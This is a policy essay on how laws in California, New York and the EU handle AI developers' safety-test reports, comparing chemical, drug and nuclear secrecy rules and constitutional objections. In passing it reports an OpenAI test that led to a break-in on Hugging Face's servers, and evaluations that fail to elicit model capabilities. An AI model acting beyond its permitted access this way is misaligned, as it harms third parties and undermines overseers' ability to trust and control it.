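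Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also lowered the fines and omitted the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains California's redaction clause almost word for word and relies on summaries as California's law does. It exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's freedom of information law and expressly gives private citizens no right to sue.

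New York's RAISE Act is stronger than California's law in a few ways. A developer must describe its framework "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty rises to $3 million for later violations. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the act, and the Department of Financial Services has a separate office to administer it that large developers must pay for.

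That office's power to make rules could matter most. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to make developers file their unredacted reports, with an index of what they had removed and why. Such a rule would leave intact the right to redact that the Act gives developers, because that right concerns published documents.

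Such a rule would also let anyone request the unredacted transparency report from the office, because the exemption from New York's FOI law covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but not the transparency reports that accompany a release. The FOI law has its own exemption for trade secrets, but a company that asks an agency to keep its trade secrets confidential must prove that it is entitled to that protection. The developer would therefore bear the burden of proof without any new legislation, unless the office exempted the filings or a court found that the rule went too far.

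### Federal override

The federal government could still override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to curb state regulation of AI, and the law firm Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge RAISE. Overriding a state law would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so the executive order alone cannot do it.

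Congress has not yet acted. In June 2026 a coalition of state lawmakers opposed the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would override state AI laws. StateScoop reported in mid-November that nobody had formally introduced it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes the words "National Transparency" and "Independent Evaluation", reached the House of Representatives on July 23. As of early December 2026, SB 53 is in force and New York's law is due to take effect on January 1. Developers could challenge either law as compelled speech.

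A frontier developer's contract with a federal body also prevails over SB 53 where the Act "strictly conflicts" with it. If a developer's testing agreement with CAISI forbade publishing the results, the agreement might override the duty to summarise them.

### Europe's confidential reports

EU rules give the regulator more information and the public less. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks, and keep documentation. It does not require them to publish the test results. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

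A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must explain why the signatory considers the risks acceptable and give the results of its evaluations. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The signatory may redact the copy it sends the office only where national security law requires it. SB 53 and RAISE give no American official a comparable right to see transcripts.

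The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summarised version of the report "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove whatever would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not mark or explain the removals. If the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, they may not have to publish a summary at all.

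Article 78 of the AI Act then requires the officials who hold the full report to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, in order to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and public security, among other interests. It does not require the company to show that any of that information is secret.

The EU's 2001 FOI regulation may offer a way round this, because it covers documents the Commission holds, including those that companies send it. The Commission must normally explain how release would damage a protected interest, and an overriding public interest outweighs commercial interests. However, the EU's courts have allowed it to presume harm for whole categories of documents, such as the files in merger cases. The Commission would very likely argue that Model Reports deserve the same presumption. If it lost that argument, a requester would have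 a better chance of getting the details of a test from the Commission than from California's government.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information. This is far more than California's $1 million. But the fine protects the regulator's access to information, and a developer would probably face little risk of one for publishing a needlessly thin summary.

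### What developers publish and leave out

Before any of these laws applied, several companies missed their own deadlines or saw no need for a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

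Under SB 53, the report is due by the day of release, and computing power determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, whatever the developer calls it. Developers still have some room for argument, because outsiders usually do not know how much computing power they used, and the Act does not count sharing a model primarily for evaluation as a release. A company might try to claim that an experimental preview is primarily for evaluation, though this would be hard to defend for a product open to paying customers.

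A report can arrive on time and still not support its conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published about dangerous capabilities. The models often did well on the tests, especially in biology and cybersecurity, but the companies concluded that the models were safe enough. Stein-Perlman found that the companies usually did not explain why, or what result would have changed their minds. He also thought that the tests often failed to draw out what the models could do. This is one researcher's reading, and it predates SB 53, but the law requires only a summary of assessments and results, which could have the same faults and still be lawful.

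Nobody appears to have published a full audit of the reports issued under SB 53 or announced a penalty under the law. Outsiders have tried to hold a company to it at least once. In February 2026, as Fortune reported, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one could not.

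The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published the framework and the rating. Someone who suspected OpenAI of omitting an awkward test result would have had no document to compare with the report and no right to request one.

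## Laws that make private companies justify secrecy

A developer that redacts a report under SB 53 must give reasons, but no official has to check them. Companies in some older industries face closer scrutiny. Steelmakers in South Africa, chemical manufacturers in the United States and drug companies in Europe can all find themselves defending the secrecy of safety records before a regulator or a judge. Five sets of rules work this way:

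| Rules | Records they reach | What the company must show to keep a record secret | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's access to information act | Any company record that someone needs to exercise or protect a right | That a listed ground for refusal applies | The company, within 30 days; then a regulator or court |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act | Information filed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Likely substantial harm to its competitive position | EPA, within 90 days, for the claims it reviews |
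| EU Regulation 2019/1381 | Studies behind an application to sell certain food and farm products | That the item is on a closed list and release could do significant harm | The European Food Safety Authority, within ten weeks |
| EU medicines rules | Clinical reports behind an application to sell a medicine | Specific and foreseeable commercial harm | The European Medicines Agency, before it publishes |
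| US nuclear licensing rules | Documents filed with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Its reasons and the expected harm, under oath | The commission, on an affidavit filed with the document |

### South Africa's right to see company records

South Africa's *Promotion of Access to Information Act, 2000* covers private bodies as well as public ones. Under section 50, a company must hand over a record if the requester needs it to exercise or protect a right and has followed the procedure, and no listed ground for refusal applies. The requester must name the right and explain the need, which someone asking a public body does not have to do. A person who wanted dangerous-capability test results would have to connect them to a right such as the constitutional right to life.

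Once the requester has done that, the procedure looks much like FOI law for public bodies. The company has 30 days to answer, which it can extend once by up to 30 more, and failure to answer counts as refusal. If it refuses, it must give adequate reasons, cite the provision it relies on, and release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If it says it cannot find the record or that none exists, it must describe its search in a sworn statement. The requester can complain to the Information Regulator or go to court, and the company cannot withhold the record from the judge on any ground. Under section 81(3), the burden of establishing that a refusal was lawful "rests on the party claiming that it so complies".

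Section 68 lets a company withhold trade secrets without proving harm. For other commercial, scientific or technical information, the company generally has to show that release would be likely to harm its interests, or could reasonably be expected to put it at a disadvantage in negotiations or competition. According to Cox Yeats' *Transparency prevails*, the Supreme Court of Appeal read "would be likely to cause harm", in the matching provision for public bodies, to mean that harm must be objectively probable and supported by evidence.

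The commercial exemption does not cover the results of product or environmental tests that would reveal a serious risk to public safety or the environment. An AI law could borrow this rule almost unchanged, but the rule has a loophole for preliminary tests that a company carries out to develop its testing methods. Dangerous-capability testing is new enough that a developer could describe many of its tests that way.

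The rule on test results also limits only the commercial exemption. Under section 66, a company must refuse if release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety, and it may refuse to protect the security of a computer system. A developer could therefore withhold a transcript about making a toxin even if it had no commercial grounds for doing so. Section 70 overrides both grounds if the record would reveal either a substantial breach of the law or an imminent and serious risk to public safety, and the public interest in release "clearly outweighs" the harm. If the two are evenly balanced, the record stays secret, unlike in the UK.

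### The steelmaker's master plan

In December 2011 the Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, a campaign group, asked ArcelorMittal South Africa, which made 90% of the country's steel products, for its Environmental Master Plan. The company's predecessor had commissioned the plan, which contained two years of pollution studies at the Vanderbijlpark works and a 20-year programme to clean up the site. The company's lawyers asked how the alliance had learned of the plan's "alleged existence", although the company had discussed it in its annual reports. In April 2012 the company refused the request, saying the alliance had not identified a right.

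In court, the company argued that the plan was out of date and scientifically flawed. It said the consultants had measured pollution against worst-case thresholds and had therefore reported unacceptable risks where pollution was within South African limits. An AI developer that set itself a cautious threshold could make a similar argument about a test its model failed.

South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the company's reasons for withholding its plan in *Company Secretary of Arcelormittal South Africa v Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance* (2014). It held that old data and even disputed methods were valuable as a baseline, and that the company could explain the flaws when it released the plan. A requester need only show that a record is "reasonably required" to protect a right. The court repeated an earlier warning against making companies open their books over minor irregularities,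 but it did not consider pollution minor.

The case is limited evidence about the burden of proof because the court did not have to apply section 81(3). ArcelorMittal relied on the requester's burden and never pleaded a ground for refusal. The dispute also took almost three years, by which time an AI model would have been replaced several times.

Two other disputes did depend on evidence of harm. The Mail & Guardian newspaper asked the organising committee of the 2010 World Cup for its tender records, and the committee said their release would harm its commercial interests. Mondaq's *Access to Information from Public Bodies* explains that the committee failed to show that it would suffer the alleged harm itself, rather than FIFA, a separate body. The headnote reproduced in Global Freedom of Expression's *MG v FIFA* (2015) adds that refusal had to be the exception. In January 2026 the Information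 Regulator ordered the Johannesburg Stock Exchange to release trading records, subject to hearing from the traders concerned. Swart, Lutuli and Jeppie report in *Nowhere to Hide* that the regulator dismissed the exchange's warnings about exposed trading strategies as speculative. The regulator also held that a contract cannot make information confidential if it is not genuinely so, which would matter to AI evaluators who sign restrictive agreements with developers.

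Both bodies had relied on the exemptions for public bodies, and the regulator treated the exchange as a public body. But the exemptions for companies use very similar wording, and the regulator has acted against companies too. Afriwise's *Landmark Ruling for Private Bodies Under PAIA* describes an enforcement notice against the mining company Sibanye, which had refused to give its compliance reports to a university law clinic. A company head who defies such a notice risks a fine or up to three years in prison.

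It is hard to tell how often South African companies refuse information requests. They must file annual counts of the requests they granted and denied, and Acts Online's *Information Regulator Reports on PAIA Compliance and Enforcement* (2025) reports that 91,096 private bodies filed for 2024/25, up from 34,460 a year earlier. But the Act requires the regulator to give parliament a breakdown of refusals only for public bodies.

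### Chemical companies and the EPA

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies could once claim confidentiality easily. Environmental Defense Fund's *Decades of Out of Control CBI* (2025), drawing on an earlier report, says they did so for half or more of the information they filed, including over 20% of their health and safety studies. They claimed it far less often in the national inventory of toxic releases, even for very similar information. The law behind that inventory, *Section 11042* of the U.S. Code, allows a trade secret claim only if the company shows each of several listed facts, including that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The comparison comes from a campaign group, and the two programmes collect different things, but it suggests that companies claim confidentiality less often when they must justify each claim.

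Congress moved the 1976 act in the same direction in 2016. Under section 14, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a company must claim confidentiality when it files the information. It must state four things:

- It has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- No other federal law requires disclosure.
- It has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would be likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position.
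- It has a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering.

The company must also file evidence for its claim, and an authorised official must certify that it is true. EPA then has 90 days to approve or deny the claim. It must review nearly every claim to hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. If it denies a claim, it sends the company written reasons and normally waits 30 days before releasing the information. If the company sues during that time, EPA generally can't release the information until a court rules.

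A company does not have to substantiate confidentiality claims about its manufacturing processes, customers, sales or production volumes, and EPA does not routinely review those claims. An AI developer would want the same treatment for its training methods and customer lists. Exempting these would probably do little harm, since a reader can usually judge a dangerous-capability test without them.

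### Safety studies outside the secrecy rules

Section 14 gives almost no protection to health and safety studies of chemicals that are already on sale, or whose makers must test them or notify EPA before manufacturing them. A company can withhold the parts that reveal how it makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture, but it cannot keep a study of the chemical's effects secret by arguing that the results would help competitors.

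Companies and campaigners have fought over what counts as part of a study. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that the whole document counts. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit sided with EPA, which treats details such as the company's name and marketing plans as separate from the study even when they appear in the same report. The court also held that EPA may publish a study but does not have to. However, if someone requests a study under FOI law, section 14 bars EPA from withholding it as commercially confidential.

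In the same judgment, the court sided with the industry on another point and struck down part of EPA's rule. That part had allowed one company to lose its secret because another company, further down the supply chain, failed to claim confidentiality for a chemical whose identity it did not know. An AI law could create the same problem if an outside evaluator or a cloud provider filed a report containing a developer's information.

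Section 14 also presumes, with some exceptions, that information about a chemical no longer deserves protection once EPA bans the chemical or phases it out. To keep the information secret, the company must file documents within 30 days and overcome a presumption that the public interest in disclosure outweighs its own interest in secrecy. A legislature could apply the same presumption to information about an AI model that its developer had withdrawn because it was dangerous, although security would be a stronger reason for secrecy there than it usually is for a banned chemical.

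### What EPA's reviews have found

At first EPA approved nearly all confidentiality claims. In an early count in the National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*, it had decided 572 cases, approving every claim in 523 and denying every claim in five. Another ten denials were awaiting the end of the appeal period. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that EPA had published the same one-sentence explanation 608 times, so outsiders could not tell what kind of information it had agreed to protect.

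The later figures are very different. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to April 1, 2025:

| Outcome | Cases | Share of final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |
| Total | 10,693 | 100% |

Companies therefore lost at least part of their claim in about four cases out of ten. Stricter review may explain some of the change, since a court ruling described in Environmental Defense Fund's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Public’s Right to Know about Chemicals in Use* required EPA to demand fuller substantiation. But the totals do not separate companies that had no good reason for secrecy from companies that filled in the forms badly, and the mix of cases may also have changed.

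EPA has struggled with the volume of claims. It reported 17,364 cases still under review, although its other totals imply about 7,500. A claim stays in force if EPA misses its deadline, so delays prolong secrecy. This may be tolerable for a chemical that stays on the market for decades, but an AI developer could keep a test result secret for a model's whole commercial life just by filing a claim and waiting for review.

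Most approved claims last ten years, and the first ones expired on June 22, 2026. A company that wants longer must ask at least 30 days before the expiry date and justify the need. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), the agency must review every request. If the company does not ask, its claim lapses without further notice. In *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026), EPA advises companies to consider first whether they still need the secrecy. An expiry date is an easy way to remove claims that nobody cares about any more, because the company has to do the work of renewing them. EPA has weakened this check somewhat by letting companies resubmit their original justification for everything except a chemical's identity, so a company could defend another decade of secrecy with reasons written ten years earlier.

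Companies have complained about the burden. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists worries about missed notices, staff turnover and the work of tracking old claims, with several thousand filings due to expire by the end of 2027. It also describes a dispute in which a judge ordered EPA to hand over about 84 unredacted notices under a protective order limiting who may see them. EPA missed the deadline and asked for a stay after one of the companies, Arkema, sued to prevent even this restricted disclosure.

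### Food and medicines in Europe

The EU's food law instead starts with a short list of what a company may ask to keep secret. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses products such as food additives, pesticides and genetically modified crops before officials decide whether to allow them. Under Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 27, 2021, EFSA must publish the studies that support an application, except for confidential information that the applicant has justified withholding, according to its guide to the procedure.

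EFSA's *Confidentiality and sanitisation* says applicants may request confidentiality only for items on a closed list. The general list covers production processes, commercial links between companies, sourcing, market shares, business strategy, and the product's exact composition. Information relevant to assessing safety loses protection even if it describes a process or composition. Other EU laws add items for particular products.

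Even for an item on the list, the applicant must give what the industry association FEFANA quotes as "verifiable justification" that publication could harm its interests to a significant degree. The harm must be serious, but the word "potentially" in the rule means it need not be probable. EFSA publishes the applicant's redacted version before deciding on the confidentiality request. It examines each request individually and has ten weeks to decide. An applicant who learns that EFSA intends to reject a request has two weeks to object or withdraw the application. EFSA can also disclose listed information when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment.

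With a closed list, the reviewer only has to consider the reasons for secrecy that are on it. EFSA's list does not include reputation, so an applicant cannot cite it. The list also omits the risk that a reader will misuse a study to hurt people, which any list written for AI would have to include.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reached a similar position through its own policy and two court cases. Under a policy in force since 2015, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. The company justifies each redaction it proposes, and EMA decides. EMA starts from the position that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. In its report on the first year of publication, EMA found commercial redactions on only about 0.01% of 1.3 million pages.

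These reviews require staff, and EMA suspended most publication under the policy in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam. It began restoring publication in 2023. EMA also releases documents on request, after redacting personal and commercially confidential data. Citeline's *EMA Cites EU Data Protection Rules, HQ Relocation For 2020 Transparency Dip* (2021) reports that EMA released markedly fewer pages this way in 2020.

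The court cases concerned requests of this kind. PTC Therapeutics made Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and wanted to keep an entire clinical study report secret. MSD Animal Health wanted to do the same with toxicology reports on Bravecto, which kills fleas and ticks on dogs. EMA had decided to release the reports with some passages removed. Both companies argued that the law should presume that all such reports are confidential, and Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court of Justice, agreed with them.

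In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* and *MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet International v EMA*, both decided on January 22, 2020, the EU Court of Justice held that the European Medicines Agency could examine the companies' reports passage by passage and did not have to apply a general presumption of confidentiality. A company that objected had to identify the passages and explain how releasing them would specifically and actually undermine its commercial interests. The risk had to be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. General statements about the value of the whole report were not enough.

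The rulings could help anyone who asks the European Commission for a developer's Model Report, because the Commission would find it hard to claim that the law requires it to presume the report should stay secret.

### Sworn statements in nuclear licensing

Under 10 CFR 2.390, a company that wants the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep commercial information in a document secret must justify the request in an affidavit filed with the document. A senior company official who has reviewed the material must sign the affidavit, which must identify where each withheld passage is, explain the basis for withholding it and state specifically what harm disclosure would cause. The commission considers whether the company has kept the information secret, whether it is publicly available, how much it cost to produce and how easily a competitor could obtain it.

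Even if a company proves all this, the commission can still deny its request to withhold a document. The commission must also apply what amounts to a public interest test, asking whether the public's right to know the basis for a licensing decision outweighs the company's competitive concern. If it denies the request, it gives reasons and at least 30 days' notice before it publishes the document.

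Reactor companies file one version of a report for the commission and a redacted version for the public. Westinghouse, for example, brackets each withheld passage and adds a small letter that refers to a list of reasons in the affidavit. Readers can see how much is missing from each page and what type of reason was given. But the same standard paragraphs recur from one affidavit to the next. Swearing an oath discourages companies from lying, but they can still give vague explanations unless the reviewer sends them back.

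### Applying these rules to AI

All of these laws except South Africa's give an official the underlying study, so the official can already read it when an argument about secrecy begins. SB 53 and RAISE require only summaries.

Officials get a company's studies because the company needs their approval, or must notify them, before it can sell or make its product. A drug company cannot sell a medicine in Europe without approval, and an American chemical company must give the EPA at least 90 days' notice before it makes a new substance. A company that withholds its studies delays its own product. The US Supreme Court relied on this exchange of data for permission to sell when it upheld some disclosure of pesticide data against a constitutional challenge in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). An AI developer can release a model in California without anyone's permission, so a similar duty there would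 depend on penalties large enough to make developers comply.

South Africa shows that a legislature can impose the burden of proof on companies without a licensing system. However, requesters there must establish a need before the company has to justify anything, and they may spend years in court. If the duty to justify secrecy applied automatically when a developer released a model, requesters would not have to establish a need, but a quick decision-maker would still be needed to avoid the long delays.

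The larger difference is in what the records contain. A toxicology report typically gives the dose at which rats became ill, and a clinical report says how many patients improved and what side effects they had. Publishing either may help a competitor, but readers rarely learn from it how to kill large numbers of people. That is why Congress could remove most confidentiality from health and safety studies as a class. A law could probably do the same for an AI test's protocol, scores and interpretation, but not for every transcript.

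Nuclear regulators have for decades handled dangerous records separately from commercial secrets. A reactor company's affidavit concerns competition, while detailed plans for guarding a plant fall under separate rules for what the commission calls Safeguards Information. Those rules restrict who may see the plans, whether or not disclosure would help a competitor. An AI developer that withheld a transcript for fear it could help someone make a bioweapon would likewise need a separate ground for secrecy, because none of the evidence in a Westinghouse affidavit would help a reviewer judge that risk.

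## Objections to placing the burden on private companies

Chemical and drug companies already have to defend some of their secrets to a regulator. AI developers can object that their records are private, that their trade secrets are property, and that a law requiring them to publish anything forces them to speak. In the United States, the objections about property and speech rest on the Constitution, so a legislature cannot override them just by passing a statute.

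### The public's own records

FOI law is based on the idea that officials work for the public. The US Supreme Court said in 1978 that it exists partly "to hold the governors accountable to the governed". Officials make their records with public money while using public power, and the US Presidential Records Act of 1978 gives the nation ownership of a president's official papers. An official who withholds a record is like an agent who keeps papers from a client, so it is reasonable to expect the official to explain why.

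An AI company does not govern the public the way a government does. Its investors paid for its records, and private parties do not normally have to explain why they withhold documents. In 1989, when journalists sought the FBI's criminal record of a private citizen, the US Supreme Court held that FOI law exists to expose what the government does, and that facts about private people in government files usually fall outside that purpose. The case concerned personal privacy, which companies do not have under the US statute, but a developer could still ask why the public should see files that no official has ever held.

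One reply is that freedom of information law can already cover private companies that do public work. Section 5 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets ministers extend the Act to a company that performs public functions or provides a public authority's services under contract. A developer that ran a system for a government department might qualify, but only for records of that work. Most dangerous-capability tests would fall outside the Act, because developers do them on models they intend to sell to everybody.

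Developers also use these tests to win trust, and customers and governments may rely on a reassuring biology score in a system card. American advertising law already requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the Federal Trade Commission can ask to see that basis. A duty to justify withholding the protocol behind a published score would go somewhat further. But this argument applies only to developers that make claims, so it would not support imposing the duty on a company that published no results.

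### Evidence that only the company holds

A better reply applies no matter who owns the records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, examines lawsuits over automated systems and finds that many end before a court considers the merits. Claimants can't get the evidence until they show why they need it, and often can't show that without the evidence. The paper calls the wider pattern the "privatization of proof", because a company that controls the evidence gains much of the court's power over the outcome.

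One example is TrueAllele, a program that helps match DNA samples to suspects. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to give a defendant its source code, partly because its methods were already public. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access. The defendant there could point to a similar program, FST, whose code contained an undocumented design choice that later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support.

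A summary of a dangerous-capability test deserves similar caution, because it usually only outlines the protocol. The people at risk may not be the company's customers. For example, Hugging Face had no say in the OpenAI test that led to the break-in on its servers.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for how much access a claimant should get. The court first asks whether the claimant needs more access to prove the claim, and whether they could prove it if they had access to everything the company has. It then divides the benefit of the requested access (what the claimant would otherwise spend to obtain the equivalent) by the risk (the company's expected financial loss). This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the events behind the claim.

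Suppose a full set of transcripts would save the claimant $2 million and cost the company an expected $4 million, while the minimum would save $1 million and cost $1 million. The ratios of savings to cost are 0.5 and 1, so the court would refuse the full set. Even if a request passes, the company can offer a less sensitive substitute that serves the same purpose, such as supervised testing, or withhold the evidence and let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion.

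This reasoning supports a fairly narrow duty because it ties access to an existing legal claim, and someone who merely fears a future attack usually has none. To fill that gap, a legislature would have to name the risks that matter, as SB 53 does in defining catastrophic risk, and limit the duty to evidence about them.

The test also counts only the company's financial risk. That may be adequate in a lawsuit, where a judge can order both sides to keep a document confidential, but publishing a bioweapons transcript mainly endangers other people. Most members of the public also could not check biology test results even if they had the whole file. Unequal access to evidence is therefore a strong reason to show the file to an expert reviewer, but a weaker reason to publish all of it.

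The objection from principle rules out a general right for anyone to see a developer's records, such as its payroll or training methods, but not a duty limited to evidence of serious risk to outsiders. That narrower duty resembles South Africa's rule that a requester must need a company's record to protect a right.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it, and publication permanently destroys it. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that AI companies depend on trade secrets more than most companies do. Copyright probably does not cover a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and patents cover only some of the rest. Competitors can also train an imitation at low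 cost on a model's answers (distillation). Paying customers can collect answers too, so the risk of distillation is mainly a reason to protect transcripts from models that are not on sale.

The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned safety data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on studies that it filed with EPA to get its pesticides registered. It sued over provisions that let EPA release such data to the public and use it in assessing competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property. Whether EPA could be taking that property depended on what the law promised when Monsanto filed the data:

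| Date of filing | What the law promised | Could release or reuse be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if compensation fell short |
| After September 1978 | Limited protection, with safety data open to disclosure | No |

Notice mattered because a company that knew the rule could decide whether registering a product was worth giving up the secret. When Monsanto filed its data under the 1972 rule, it relied on a promise that the data would stay confidential.

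In a footnote to the judgment, the Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If the public learns that a product has harmful side effects and stops buying it, the company loses sales, but the government has not taken a trade secret. On this reasoning, an AI developer whose customers left after seeing an alarming test result would have no claim for those losses.

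In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity. The law let the state publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication could reduce risks to public health. According to Musser, the case is the only one in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

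The two judges in the majority gave different reasons for finding a taking. One thought publication completely destroyed the property, which automatically makes a regulation a taking. The other would have limited that rule to land and applied the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which considers the owner's economic loss and reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. The tobacco companies had notice of the disclosure requirement, but in return they got only permission to keep selling cigarettes.

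The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), after the government had demanded part of farmers' raisin crops. It held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property. The Court distinguished Monsanto's case because the pesticide was dangerous, while raisins are a healthy snack. A model that could help somebody make a bioweapon is more like the pesticide. But a developer in California needs no licence, so the state gives it nothing in exchange for its secrets.

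These cases suggest that forced publication requires compensation if the information is a real trade secret, publication would hand its value to competitors, and the company reasonably expected secrecy when it created or filed the information. The company's claim to compensation is weaker if it receives a valuable licence in return.

The burden of proof alone takes very little property from developers, because a developer can keep any trade secret it proves and loses no property if it has none. The constitutional difficulty comes from a public interest test, which could let an official publish a secret even after the company had proved it.

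Oregon has such a test in its law on drug prices. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judges Koh and Bea disagreed about whether the law violated freedom of speech, but they agreed that the industry's takings challenge failed. Because the industry had challenged every possible use of the test at once, a company could still sue over a particular release. Drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets under the law by December 2023, and Oregon had not published any of them when the court ruled.

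The industry association PhRMA (2026) told the Supreme Court that the ruling leaves drug companies with no takings claim for their trade secrets. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

A legislature that wants a public interest test should announce it before developers run the capability tests it will cover. SB 53 complicates this because it has no public interest test. If California later disclosed trade secrets in records made under the law, developers could compare themselves to Monsanto in the 1970s. Arbitration might reduce the risk. Musser points out that the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that required pesticide companies to seek compensation from an arbitrator before going to court, and that such a route makes judges less likely to strike down a whole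 statute.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects silence as well as speech. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that legislators favour disclosure laws because they are cheap for the government, which creates a form and leaves companies to fill it in. Morgan considers Oregon's law as harmful as corporate espionage.

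A developer could also object that an FOI-style law reverses the usual burden of proof. The government normally has to justify compelling speech, but this law would make the company justify its silence. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court held that California could not make veterans prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government before they could claim a tax exemption. That precedent probably would not defeat a well-drafted duty, because the case involved political advocacy and courts give states more freedom to require companies to disclose facts about their products, but the state would still have to defend the law as a whole.

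How hard that would be depends on which of three standards a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them roughly as follows:

| Standard | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what somebody says | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | Directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
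| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | Reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

Ohio lawyer Philip Zauderer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

The Court narrowed this easy standard in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to display a notice about the state's free and low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned services the state provided and abortion is a controversial subject. It also said it was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or of required disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products.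 Both a developer's supporters and its opponents could therefore cite the case.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer parallel to AI. California required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and blocked those reports because they would reveal the companies' opinions on divisive subjects. The court suggested that the state could still require a company to publish its existing policies. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, because businesses would have to give their opinion of that risk.

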